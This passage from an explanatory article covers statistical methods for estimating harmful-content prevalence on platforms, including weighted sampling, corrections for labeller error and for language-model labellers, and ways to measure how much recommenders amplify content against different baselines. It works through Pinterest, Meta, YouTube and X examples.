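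The simulation also covers cases where the tilt is too strong or the risk score is out of date. The table gives results for 10,000 labels with a = 1. The values for b = 0 follow from the 46% figure and the sampling formula.

| Exponent on risk (b) | Quality of the risk score | Harmful share of the sample | Kish effective sample size | Interval width (b = 1 with good scores is 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
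| 0 | Not used | 0.5% | 10,000 | about 1.9 |
| 1 | Good | 1.9% | 4,300 | 1.0 |
| 1 | Somewhat stale | 1.2% | 4,300 | 1.3 |
| 1 | Very stale | 0.8% | 4,900 | 1.6 |
| 4 | Good | 20% | about 100 | 2.9 |

With b = 4, one in five labeled items is harmful, but the interval is about one and a half times as wide as it would be if Pinterest had ignored the risk score. Low-scoring items are so unlikely to be selected that each one in the sample represents a very large number of views, so a handful of them determine the whole estimate.

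The Kish effective sample size, named after the statistician Leslie Kish, gives warning of this. Its formula is

effective sample size = (Σ Cᵢ / pᵢ)² / Σ (Cᵢ / pᵢ)²

The result is m, the actual number of labels, when every label stands for the same number of views, and close to 1 when one label carries nearly all the weight. At b = 4, the result for the 10,000 labels is about 100, as if only that many labels shared all the weight equally.

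A high effective sample size doesn't guarantee a narrow interval, however, because it depends only on how uneven the weights are, not on how many harmful items the sample contains. In the table, it rises slightly when the scores become very stale, even though the interval widens by 63%. For the best split in the worked example, it is about 7,900, although the estimate is as precise as one from 61,000 random labels. Pinterest's dashboards therefore also show the number of harmful items in the sample.

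The best exponent depends on how a system's scores relate to the probability of harm, so a company can't just copy one from another system. In Pinterest's simulation, values of b between 1 and 2 gave the narrowest intervals, whereas Liu's square-root rule sets b at 0.5. The two results are compatible because Liu's rule applies to scores that are true probabilities, and the simulated scores were not. An item with a score of 0.8 was more than 70,000 times as likely to be harmful as an item with a score of 0.2, so even squaring the score understated the difference. A company should check how often items at each score turn out to be harmful before it chooses an exponent. Dobi and colleagues advise using the smallest exponent that finds enough harmful items.

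Another safeguard is to draw part of the sample by views alone. Liu suggests between 10% and 50%. If the share is 20%, no label can count for more than five times what it would in a plain random sample of views. The floor of 0.000001 in Pinterest's simulation protects much less, because it guarantees only that every item has some chance of selection. Facebook's *ml_sampler*, an open-source tool that the company archived in 2021, instead spreads the sample roughly evenly across the range of scores. In its demonstration, sampling in direct proportion to the score gave the narrowest margins of error when the classifier was good but lost precision when the classifier was worse. Precision depended less on the classifier's quality when the sample was spread evenly.

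### Figures by country or surface

A company will also want to know where the harm is, for example in which country, or whether people see it in the home feed or in search. It doesn't need a new sample for each question. For every sampled item, Pinterest stores how many of its views came from each segment. It then calculates

θ₉ = Σ (C₉ᵢYᵢ / pᵢ) / Σ (C₉ᵢ / pᵢ)

where C₉ᵢ is the number of views that item i received in the chosen segment, here numbered 9. The labels and the chances of selection stay the same. If a harmful item had 700 views in the home feed and 300 in search, one label contributes to both figures. When the logs already give the segment's total views, the company can use that total and estimate only the harmful views.

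The same method works for the age of the content or any other property in the logs, including one that nobody thought of when drawing the sample. Applied to age, it can show whether a rise in prevalence comes from new posts that reviewers haven't reached or from old posts that are circulating again.

But estimates for small segments are imprecise. Suppose a country has 4% of the views in the worked example and the same mix of high-risk and low-risk content. Only about 400 of the 10,000 labels come from there, so the margin is five times as wide, about ±0.125 percentage points around a prevalence of 0.10%. To match the platform-wide precision, the company would need 25 times as many labels overall or a separate sample for that country. Pinterest collects more labels each day when it needs finer breakdowns.

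Someone who looks through many segments will also find differences due to chance. If a dashboard shows 95% intervals for 50 countries, two or three will probably miss the true value even when the method is working perfectly. An experiment that covers 1% of users is also a small segment. Its margin of error is ten times as wide as the platform's, so the daily sample is usually too small to show whether a change to the ranker affected prevalence.

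## Correcting for labelling mistakes and reading the trend

The margin of error leaves out mistakes by the people and models that label the sample, and collecting more labels does not remove those mistakes. For a rare harm, the resulting error in the estimate can be as large as the prevalence.

Two rates describe a labeller's mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of harmful items that the labeller catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the labeller wrongly marks as harmful. Dobi and colleagues combine them in one formula:

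measured prevalence = rP + f(1 − P)

where P is the true prevalence, r is the sensitivity and f is the false positive rate. Suppose P is 0.1%, r is 90% and f is 0.1%. A million views would then divide as follows.

| | All views | Labelled harmful | Labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999,000 | 999 | 998,001 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,899 | 998,101 |

Although the labeller is right 99.9% of the time, the measured prevalence is 0.19%, almost twice the true figure, and more than half of the views labelled harmful are harmless.

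False positives cause most of the error because harmless views far outnumber harmful ones. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 50%, the labeller would miss another 400 harmful views, whereas if the false positive rate doubled to 0.2%, it would wrongly mark another 999 harmless views as harmful. With the rates in the table, the measured figure is too high whenever true prevalence is below about 1%, as it is for nearly all the harms that platforms report.

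These mistakes also distort trends. If true prevalence halves to 0.05%, the measured figure falls by only about a quarter, from 0.19% to 0.145%. If a new labeller has a false positive rate of 0.15%, the measured figure rises from 0.19% to 0.24% even though nothing on the platform has changed.

In a sample tilted towards risky content, a few mistakes can have a large effect. In the earlier example with 10,000 labels, each of the 7,757 low-risk labels stood for about 128 views. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the labeller would wrongly mark about eight of those items as harmful, and the estimate would rise by about 0.1 percentage points. When the estimate rises suddenly, Pinterest therefore labels the same items again and sends the items labelled harmful that most affect the estimate to policy experts before it accepts that prevalence has gone up.

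### Correcting the estimate

If the company knows both error rates, it can solve the formula for P:

P = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978 for screening tests. In the example, it gives (0.1899% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%) = 0.1%, the true prevalence.

In practice, the company has to estimate the error rates, and estimating a small false positive rate precisely takes many expert checks. Suppose experts check 10,000 randomly chosen harmless views and find that the labeller wrongly marked ten. The estimate of the false positive rate, f, is then 0.1% ± 0.06 percentage points. Even if the company knew everything else exactly, the corrected prevalence would be 0.10% ± 0.07 points. To estimate f to within 0.02 points, experts would have to check about 96,000 harmless views. If the estimate of f exceeds the measured prevalence, the correction gives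 a negative prevalence.

The company must also estimate the error rates on a sample drawn in the same way as the one it wants to correct. Suppose 1% of harmless views are of borderline content, and the labeller wrongly marks 9% of those but only 0.01% of the rest. The false positive rate across all harmless views is 0.1%. In a test set where half the harmless items are borderline, the rate would be 4.5%, and subtracting that from a measured prevalence of 0.19% would give a negative number.

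Popularity matters for the same reason. If the labeller mislabels widely viewed items more often, a validation set that counts every item once will understate the error. Pinterest sends human reviewers a random part of each day's sample, and Dobi and colleagues weight the results using the same selection probabilities they use for prevalence. The resulting error rates apply to views, as the formula requires.

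Because the correction adds uncertainty, Pinterest normally shows the uncorrected figure on its internal dashboards and monitors the error rates separately. It applies the correction when the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of measured prevalence, or when the gap between the labeller and human reviewers approaches the smallest change the metric can reliably detect. In the example above, f is more than half of the measured figure, so Pinterest would apply the correction.

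Pinterest's experts find that most false positives are borderline items and few are entirely innocent. A prevalence figure inflated by them may therefore track something that makes the product worse for users. The company still counts them as errors because it defines prevalence by its written policy. Otherwise, the amount of borderline content in the figure would depend on how strict the labeller was.

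### Labelling with language models

At Pinterest, a language model receives the images or video frames, the title and other text, and a description of the policy that experts have reviewed. It returns a label, a short reason and a confidence level. Engineers adjust the prompt to reduce false positives while keeping sensitivity above a set minimum.

Pinterest tests each prompt on a gold set, a collection of items labelled by policy experts. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company builds one. The experts have limited time, so they start with content that a separate model has identified as unlike anything already in the set. The gold set for adult content has a balanced mix of harmful and harmless items, which makes it good for comparing labellers but unsuitable for estimating the false positive rate on ordinary views.

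Tian and colleagues also check whether labellers agree with one another. Raw agreement is a poor measure for rare harms. If two labellers each mark one item in 1,000 at random, they will agree on 99.8% of items without having read any of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the two random labellers, κ is about zero. A high κ shows only that labellers agree with each other. If they do not also agree with the experts, they are probably misreading the policy in the same way, and adding more labellers will not help.

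Dobi and colleagues report that their language model came within about 3.2% of human reviewers on accuracy and 0.5% on F1, a score that combines sensitivity with the share of flagged items that are really harmful. Those numbers match Tian and colleagues' results for GPT-4.1, which had a false positive rate 20 percentage points higher than a single human reviewer's. The table below compares GPT-4.1 with other labellers from the two papers, showing differences in percentage points relative to one trained reviewer who is not a policy expert.

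| Labeller | Gold set | Sensitivity | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three human reviewers | Adult content | +4.0 | −2.8 | +3.4 |
| GPT-4.1, balanced prompt | Adult content | +9.0 | +20.0 | −0.5 |
| GPT-5, prompt to minimise false positives | Adult content | −10.3 | −0.5 | −6.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Policy area A | +4.0 | +3.3 | +0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Policy area A | −14.0 | −2.7 | −8.8 |
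| Majority of three language-model calls | Policy area A | −5.0 | −2.7 | −1.8 |

On a balanced gold set, GPT-4.1's F1 is close to a human's because its higher sensitivity nearly makes up for its extra false positives. For measuring a rare harm, GPT-5 with the stricter prompt would probably be better, despite its much lower F1. Its false positive rate is slightly below the human one, and its lower sensitivity has a limited effect that the company can correct. A majority vote of three language-model calls looks better still, although its results come from a different gold set. A claim that a model performs "on par with" human reviewers therefore means little for prevalence unless the company also reports the false positive rate.

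The advantage of language models is that they can label more content. According to Tian and colleagues, Pinterest cut its costs by a factor of more than 30 when it replaced a majority vote of three human reviewers with a language model. Without such savings, it could hardly label a large sample every day.

Changing the model that labels content can look like a change in the content itself. In policy area A, Gemini 3.1 Pro's sensitivity (the share of harmful items it caught) was 18 percentage points higher than Claude Opus 4.6's. If a company switched from a model with 90% sensitivity to one with 72%, and neither produced false positives, measured prevalence would fall by a fifth. The gap between models could be smaller on ordinary content, which has fewer difficult cases than a gold set.

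Pinterest keeps the model on a fixed version where it can and tests every update before using it. It regularly reruns the same model and prompt on an unchanged gold set to detect technical faults, since the results should stay the same. It also regularly runs them on newly added items to check whether the model labels new kinds of content accurately. When the policy itself changes, experts relabel the gold set under the new rules, which shows how many items the new rules classify differently.

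### The smallest change a metric can detect

A company that sees prevalence fall from 0.100% to 0.095% needs to know whether that could be chance. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true change that a test has a good chance of finding. Pinterest sets that chance at 80% and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. To compare one week's average with another's, Dobi and colleagues use the approximation

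minimum detectable effect ≈ 0.76 × h / P

where h is the margin of error for a single day. With 10,000 labels and the best split in the earlier example, h was 0.025 points at a prevalence of 0.10%, so the smallest detectable change from week to week is about 19%. A plain random sample would give 47%. To detect a change of 5%, the company would need almost 150,000 labels a day.

Pinterest reports the following values for three policy areas.

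| Policy area | Labels per day | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 6.0% |
| B | 100,000 | 6.5% |
| C | 10,000 | 5.0% |

Area C has the fewest labels but the smallest detectable change. The harm there is probably much more common than 0.10%, or the risk score separates it from other content much better. A company therefore cannot use another company's table to decide how many labels it needs.

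The effect is a percentage of measured prevalence, so when many of the labels are false positives, the percentage change in true prevalence is larger. If measured prevalence is 0.19% and true prevalence is 0.10%, a 5% change in the measured figure corresponds to a change of more than 10% in true prevalence.

The approximation also assumes that errors on different days are independent. In many of Pinterest's policy areas, labelling decisions and shifts in the topics people post about cause more of the daily variation than sampling does. More labels will not remove the variation from these two causes, so Pinterest checks the calculated values against past fluctuations in the metric. A result below the minimum detectable effect does not show that prevalence has stayed the same, because the test may have missed a change.

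### Meta's figures for violent and graphic content

When measured prevalence changes by more than chance can explain, a company can separate a real change from a change in labelling by keeping old samples and relabelling them. Suppose it measured 0.10% in January, retrained its reviewers, and measured 0.16% in June. If the retrained reviewers label the January sample again and get 0.14%, then 0.04 percentage points of the rise came from the retraining and 0.02 from a change in what people saw. Readers of a published series rarely have such a comparison, so they must rely on the company's explanations.

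Meta's figures for violent and graphic content on Facebook show how hard it can be to tell a change in content from a change in labelling. Reviewers have to use judgement, because Meta removes content that glorifies violence but allows some graphic content that raises awareness of events. Training them to draw this line differently can change the figure considerably. Meta reported such a change in *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024), attributing a rise in the figure to better labelling and denying that Facebook had more violating content.

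Prevalence has since roughly tripled.

| Quarter | Published prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of violating content, and work to reduce enforcement mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Changes to reduce enforcement mistakes in Q2, then largely reviewer training and new review workflows in Q3 |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
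| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The first rise appears to be real. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes how the company, after relaxing its rules in January, began requiring more confidence before removing a post. As a result, fewer posts are removed by mistake, but more violating posts stay up. In *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta attributed a further rise to the same cause and said it had taken steps to limit the increase.

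In *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta gave a different explanation. It attributed increases in several categories, including this one, largely to reviewer training and new workflows that affected how reviewers labelled the samples. Some of the increase may still have been real. The fall in the fourth quarter should be real, since Meta credited it to better detection.

We can use these explanations to put rough limits on the real change. Using the midpoint of each range, measured prevalence rose by about 0.14 percentage points between late 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. About 0.105 points of the increase occurred between the first and third quarters of 2025, when both enforcement and labelling changed. The real rise over the whole period was therefore between about 0.035 points, if nearly all of that increase came from labelling, and 0.14 points, if none of it did.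 These limits are approximate because a more sensitive labeller also makes later changes look larger.

A change in labelling is also a reason to reconsider the earlier figures. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in the fourth quarter of 2025, and Meta again attributed the change to reviewer training and workflows. If the whole increase came from catching more violations, reviewers had previously caught at most about 65% of violations. If it came from more false positives, the new figure is too high. In both cases, the old and new figures need an adjustment before they can be compared as a trend.

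The latest rise is harder to interpret. The AI measurement that Meta announced in March 2026 was due to appear in its next reports. *Integrity Reports, H2 2026* (2026) was the next release and included the enforcement figures for the first half of the year. In its overview of those figures, Meta attributed the rise in violent and graphic content to real-world events and did not mention a new way of labelling.

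Over the same two quarters, prevalence in this category also rose by 0.05 percentage points on Instagram, from 0.09–0.10% to 0.14–0.15%. Violent events could have raised it on both platforms. But a new labeller with a false positive rate 0.05 points higher would produce the same pattern, because when a harm is rare, false positives add about the same number of points whatever its starting prevalence. Meta could show whether the labelling change caused the rise by publishing results for one sample labelled by both the old and new labellers.

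Nudity on Facebook fell in the same period, from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, and Meta credited language models that found violations its systems had been missing. This could well be a real improvement. But if similar models both remove nudity and label the sample, they may miss the same violations, and the figure would then leave those out. Human reviewers would need to check part of the sample to rule this out.

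### YouTube's violative view rate

YouTube's series is longer, and Google's *Transparency Report* gives a lower and upper bound for each quarter. Some of them are below.

| Quarter | Violative view rate |
|---|---|
| Q4 2017 | 0.63–0.72% |
| Q4 2018 | 0.23–0.27% |
| Q4 2019 | 0.16–0.18% |
| Q4 2020 | 0.16–0.18% |
| Q2 2021 | 0.19–0.21% |
| Q3 2021 | 0.09–0.11% |
| Q4 2022 | 0.09–0.11% |
| Q4 2023 | 0.11–0.12% |
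| Q4 2024 | 0.08–0.09% |

The rate fell by about 87% in seven years, but most of the decline happened early. It was already down about 69% by the first quarter of 2019. When YouTube first published the series in 2021, it credited the fall largely to its investments in machine learning.

The decline is probably mostly real, since labelling mistakes alone are unlikely to explain such a large drop. False positives are part of the measured rate, so the reviewers' false positive rate in late 2024 cannot have been much above 0.09%. If it had been the same in 2017, false positives would have made up only a small part of the rate then, and the true decline would have been steeper than the published one. The early fall could be an illusion only if reviewers had started missing most of the violations they used to catch, or had made far more false positives in 2017. Either is possible, and Barnett did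 not assess the quality of the reviewers in his review of the sampling method.

The rate halved in the third quarter of 2021, from 0.19–0.21% to 0.09–0.11%, after almost two years with little change. Sampling error is far too small to account for this drop. YouTube's log of visible changes to its enforcement reporting has no entry for 2021. Google says that it keeps improving its method and that the figures reflect the most current method as of the period reported, but this leaves unclear whether it recalculated earlier quarters.

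Without an explanation, it is safer to read the series in two parts. From late 2017 to the second quarter of 2021, the rate fell by about 70%. From the third quarter of 2021 to the end of 2024, it fell by about 15% overall, but rose as high as 0.12–0.14% during that period. A single trend line through all seven years would hide how little progress there was after 2021.

Changes in the rules complicate the comparison further. YouTube recorded a slight increase in the rate after it tightened its policy on online gambling in early 2025. The rate could have risen even if people watched the same videos as before, because more of those videos counted as violations. In November 2025, YouTube announced that it would extend the gambling policy to items such as digital goods with real-world monetary value, which could raise the rate again. YouTube could keep the trend readable by labelling one sample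 under both the old and the new rules and publishing both results.

The rate also leaves out borderline videos. Google (2025) acknowledged in its risk assessment under EU law that removals alone do not deal with harmful content that comes close to violating its policies.

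## Measuring what the recommender itself adds

Suppose Platform A and Platform B both have a prevalence of 0.10%. If each company switched its users to a chronological feed, prevalence would be 0.05% on Platform A and 0.20% on Platform B. Platform A's recommender therefore doubles the harmful share of what people see and Platform B's halves it, but both companies publish the same figure.

Measuring what a recommender adds requires comparing it with a baseline. In *Making Amplification Measurable*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) define relative amplification as the change in how widely content spreads under one algorithm compared with another, with user behaviour held constant. They ask anyone who reports this figure to specify the content, the baseline and the period of the comparison. They also prefer counting views to counting likes or shares, because people have little control over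 which posts appear in their feeds, while likes depend more on the users than on the algorithm.

The main difficulty is holding user behaviour constant, because a ranked feed changes how long people stay, whom they follow and what they post. Whether to include these responses in the measurement depends on the question being studied, and including them can change the result a great deal.

### The prevalence ratio and the exposure ratio

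Suppose the average user of a platform would see 100 posts a day in a chronological feed, 0.08% of them harmful. In the ranked feed, the same user sees 150 posts a day, 0.10% of them harmful. The daily totals for 1,000 users are:

| | Chronological feed | Ranked feed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All views | 100,000 | 150,000 | 1.50 |
| Prevalence | 0.08% | 0.10% | 1.25 |
| Harmful views (exposure) | 80 | 150 | 1.88 |

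The exposure ratio is the prevalence ratio multiplied by the ratio of total views. Many studies subtract 1 and report a percentage, so a ratio of 1.25 is reported as 25% amplification.

The prevalence ratio is closer to the definition above, because it ignores the extra time people spend in the ranked feed. But that extra time accounts for much of the harm. Of the 70 additional harmful views, 20 would occur if people saw the ranked feed's mix but still stopped after 100 posts. Another 40 would occur if they saw 150 posts with the old mix, and the last 10 occur only with both changes. Companies build engagement rankers partly to make people stay longer, so it would be odd to leave this effect out when describing what the ranker does.

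The two ratios can give opposite results. *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter* (Bandy and Lazovich, 2023) found experimentally that a slightly smaller share of the tweets people saw was marginally abusive when they had the ranked timeline. But those people also tended to see more tweets, so they saw more abusive ones in total. Twitter and a critic could each have cited the result that supported their view of whether ranking reduced or increased abuse.

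A category's share of the feed can also change while the number of posts in that category stays the same, if other kinds of posts enter or leave the feed. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) describes an intervention after which the political share of the feed changed greatly but the volume of political posts barely changed.

A company needs different data for each ratio. For the prevalence ratio, it can record which posts the chronological feed would have shown each time someone opens the app, then sample and label posts from both that list and the recommended one. Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich mention this option in *The Myth of "The Algorithm"* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Nobody sees the chronological list, so the records can't show how long people would have scrolled through it. For the exposure ratio, the company therefore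 has to give a random group of users the chronological feed and count what they view.

Labelling mistakes pull the prevalence ratio towards 1. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the labeller from the earlier example would measure 0.172% in the chronological feed and 0.190% in the ranked one. The ratio would be 1.10 instead of 1.25, because false positives add about 0.1 percentage points to both measurements. A company that finds little amplification of a rare harm should therefore check its false positive rate before accepting the result.

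### What each baseline answers

Stray and colleagues say that no baseline is correct or neutral for every purpose, and they recommend comparing more than two algorithms. The table compares a ranked feed that has a prevalence of 0.10% with five baselines whose prevalences are invented.

| Baseline | Question it answers | Prevalence under the baseline | Prevalence ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | What changes when ranking replaces recent posts from followed accounts? | 0.08% | 1.25 |
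| Random order | Does the ranker favour harmful posts among its candidates? | 0.15% | 0.67 |
| Unpersonalised ranking | What does tailoring the feed to each person add? | 0.05% | 2.00 |
| Previous version | Did the latest change help? | 0.11% | 0.91 |
| Only what users sought out | What would people see without recommendations? | 0.04% | 2.50 |

With these numbers, both the company and a critic would be right if the company said that its ranker cuts the harmful share by a third and the critic said that recommendations multiply it by two and a half.

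Researchers most often use the chronological feed as the baseline, partly because some platforms offer one. In *What Will "Amplification" Mean in Court?*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022) point out that such a feed gives more views to accounts that frequently post, doesn't filter spam, and can contain a higher proportion of borderline content than a ranked feed. A ranker can look good by comparison merely by filtering out spam. On Facebook, researchers also have to decide whether the feed includes posts from groups or posts that friends have commented on. On YouTube or Spotify, a chronological list of everything new would be useless.

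The usual comparison between a ranked feed and a chronological one also changes which posts appear, not just their order. X's ranked feed, unlike its chronological one, includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. If the ranked feed contains more harm, the cause could be the scoring formula or the wider pool of posts, and the company would fix these differently. Shuffling the candidate posts that the ranker scores would isolate the effect of the scoring. But it would hide any harm that comes from how the company chose those candidates, and hardly anyone would use a feed of a few thousand shuffled posts.

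Comparing the recommender with an unpersonalised ranking, such as the most popular posts overall, shows what personalisation adds. But popularity is not a neutral baseline, because it partly results from earlier recommendations. A prevalence ratio would also stay the same if personalisation concentrated the same number of harmful views on fewer people.

The previous version is the natural baseline for deciding whether to ship a change, and companies already use it in A/B tests. But this comparison doesn't show whether the previous version was any good. Small increases can also pass one at a time and compound, so ten changes that each raise prevalence by 2% raise it by 22% in total.

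Comparing a recommender with what users sought out is hard. The logs show which views followed a search or a subscription and which followed a recommendation, but not whether a user would have found the recommended item anyway. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of someone who visits Amazon for winter gloves and clicks on a recommended hat. That person might otherwise have searched for a hat, so counting the click can overstate what the recommender caused. It is also unclear what counts as seeking something out. Stray and colleagues ask whether someone who searches for "politics" and gets conspiracy theories about politicians intended to see them.

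The law hasn't settled which baseline to use. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess systemic risks, and one of its recitals says they should take algorithmic amplification into account where it contributes to those risks. The Act does not define amplification. *Bridging Policy and Research under the DSA* (Katzy-Reinshagen, Beyer and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice of baseline as central to the debate about the term.

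### Experiments with real users

When Twitter introduced its ranked timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the chronological one, which created an unusually good baseline. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2021) compared this holdout with a sample of 4% of users who had the ranked timeline, using tweets by legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020.

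Their amplification ratio compares how many users in each group encountered a tweet from a given party, adjusted for group size, so it measures reach rather than views. Ranking increased the reach of all the major parties, and in six of the seven countries it helped the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. In Canada, amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals, and in the UK it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones.

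These results cover a ranker from 2020 and political content in general, which isn't necessarily harmful. They probably understate the ranker's effect, because people in the holdout still saw tweets that users of the ranked timeline had found and passed on. Any experiment on a social network has this problem, and random assignment doesn't remove it.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared two timelines for the same person at the same moment. In February 2023, 806 Twitter users in the US installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets from their ranked timeline, while the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order. Both lists came from a single moment, so the ranked timeline could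 not make people stay longer or follow new accounts during the study.

The ranked tweets expressed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents than the chronological ones did, by 0.24 standard deviations, and more anger, by 0.47. The standard deviations are those of ratings within the chronological timeline, so these figures can't be converted directly into prevalence ratios. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Readers felt worse about their opponents after reading the ranked tweets. They said they wanted the political tweets in the ranked timeline less than those in the chronological one, although they slightly preferred the ranked timeline overall.

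Milli and colleagues used the ratings to build another baseline from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than the ranked timeline. But hostility fell almost entirely because there were fewer tweets attacking the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. A feed based on what users say they want can therefore look less divisive on average and still show them about as much contempt for their opponents.

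*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and longer experiment, which randomly assigned US users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The study was completed by 4,965 users, some of whom also ran an extension that captured the first 100 posts in each feed. The ranked feed contained 19.9% more conservative posts and 3.1% more liberal ones than the chronological feed. It contained 27.4% more posts by political activists and 58.1% fewer by news organisations.

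Users who switched from the chronological to the ranked feed became more engaged, and their positions on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on a combined index. Users who switched the other way showed no comparable change in their views. Turning a ranker on can therefore have a larger effect than turning it off, so a company that only tests turning it off may conclude that it has little influence.

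The result also depends on when it is measured. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a switch to a chronological feed month by month and found that it would increase engagement in about a third of the months. If the same is true of views, the 1.50 in the worked example could fall below 1 in some months, and a company would need to repeat the measurement rather than rely on one experiment.

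### Audits with automated accounts

Researchers outside the platform who can't assign its users to feeds can audit it with automated accounts, often called sock puppets, and record what it shows those accounts.

In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X in the weeks after the November 2024 US election. A language model controlled each account according to one of 14 personas, built from census data and a survey of political types. The model read each post and decided whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. Each account was scheduled for eight sessions a day of about ten minutes each, four in the ranked feed and four in the chronological one.

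A classifier marked 3.9% of posts in the chronological feed as toxic, and the share was 39.2% higher in the ranked feed, with a 95% range of 14.4% to 69.7%. Posts that set groups against each other made up 14.0% of the chronological feed and were 32.3% more common in the ranked feed. These percentages are relative to different starting shares, so they amount to about 1.5 more toxic posts and about 4.5 more divisive posts in every 100.

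The average also hid a large difference between users. The ranked feed contained 80.3% more toxic posts than the chronological one for left-leaning personas, but there was no clear difference for right-leaning personas.

The audit used new accounts and required them to react to at least one post in five, so the ranker may have treated them differently from established users. The sessions also had a fixed length, so the audit estimates only a prevalence ratio and can't show whether the ranked feed would keep real people scrolling for longer.

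YouTube has no useful chronological feed, so *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) uses real viewing histories as a baseline. The sample of 125 users deliberately includes many heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each user, four logged-in bots first watched the same 60 videos from the user's history, so that YouTube would treat them alike. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in that history, while the other three switched to fixed rules, such as always playing the top recommendation in the sidebar or picking a random video from the homepage.

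The rule-following bots ended up with less partisan videos than the real users had watched, and the gap was widest for the heaviest far-right viewers. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that users' preferences mostly explain what they watch and that the recommender, if anything, moderates it. When other bots switched from far-right to moderate videos, far-right videos almost vanished from the sidebar within about 30 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

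This is good evidence that handing every choice to YouTube's recommender would not, on average, have made these users' viewing more partisan. It is weaker evidence about a YouTube without recommendations, because the real histories used as the baseline already include videos that people found through the recommender. The study also scored whole channels for partisanship, so using its scores to measure harm could flag harmless partisan channels and miss harmful videos that aren't political.

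Most of these studies did not measure harmful content.

| Study | Baseline | Content measured | Main result for the recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huszár and colleagues | Chronological feed, long-term holdout | Political | Greater reach for all major parties |
| Bandy and Lazovich | Chronological feed | Harmful (marginally abusive) | Slightly smaller share, more views in total |
| Milli and colleagues | Chronological feed, same user and moment | Divisive | More hostility and anger |
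| Gauthier and colleagues | Chronological feed | Political | More conservative and activist posts, less news |
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues | Real users' viewing histories | Political (partisan) | Less partisan viewing |
| Morosini and colleagues | Chronological feed, same account | Harmful (toxic), divisive and political | More of all three |

The two studies that did measure harmful content got different results for its share of the feed. Bandy and Lazovich found slightly less in Twitter's ranked timeline, and Morosini and colleagues found considerably more in X's. Both results may be right, because the platform had changed owners and rankers in between, and the studies used different classifiers and different kinds of accounts. The two rankers may also have penalised toxic posts to different degrees.

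Neither study estimates how much the recommender amplifies content that breaks a platform's rules. That would be hard to do with a sample like the one Morosini and colleagues collected, which had just over 200,000 posts. At a prevalence of 0.05%, about 100 of them would be harmful, or 50 in each feed. Even if the feeds were equally harmful, the ratio of harmful posts between them could range from about 0.7 to 1.5 by chance. It would therefore be hard to measure the amplification of rare violations without the company's own data.

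### When past ranking has shaped the baseline

Lum and Lazovich object that no neutral baseline exists. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, but people find many of those accounts through the ranked feed, search results or suggestions of whom to follow. If these systems favoured certain accounts in the past, the chronological feed will contain more of their posts. Using the chronological feed as the baseline therefore also subtracts the recommender's past effect.

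They illustrate this with a simulation of 100 accounts with identical interests. In each round, the ranker shows every user the most relevant posts but gives a few favoured accounts an unearned boost, and users have a 5% chance of following each account they see. After 50 rounds, the researchers compare the ranked feed with a chronological one. If the boost has stayed the same, they measure no amplification, however large the boost is. If the earlier rounds had no boost, a large boost gives the favoured accounts about four times as many views as the chronological feed does. If the ranker used to give a large boost and now gives a small one, the favoured accounts appear to be at a disadvantage.

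Real people don't follow accounts at random, so the fourfold figure doesn't apply to actual platforms. But the experiment on X found the same mechanism. Gauthier and colleagues moved some users from the chronological feed to the ranked one and left others on the chronological feed. After seven weeks, posts by conservative accounts were 60% more common in the chronological feeds of the users they had moved than in those of the users who had stayed, a difference of 9 percentage points (95% range 2.6 to 15.5). The ranker had therefore changed the chronological feed, which researchers would use as the baseline for judging it.

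Comparing the ranker with a chronological feed is still useful despite this objection, because a company often needs to know what would happen if it changed the ranker now, with the network as it is. Today's chronological feed is a reasonable baseline for that question, but it doesn't show what people would see if the recommender had never existed. A finding of no amplification can therefore be correct about a change made now, even if the ranker did great damage in earlier years.

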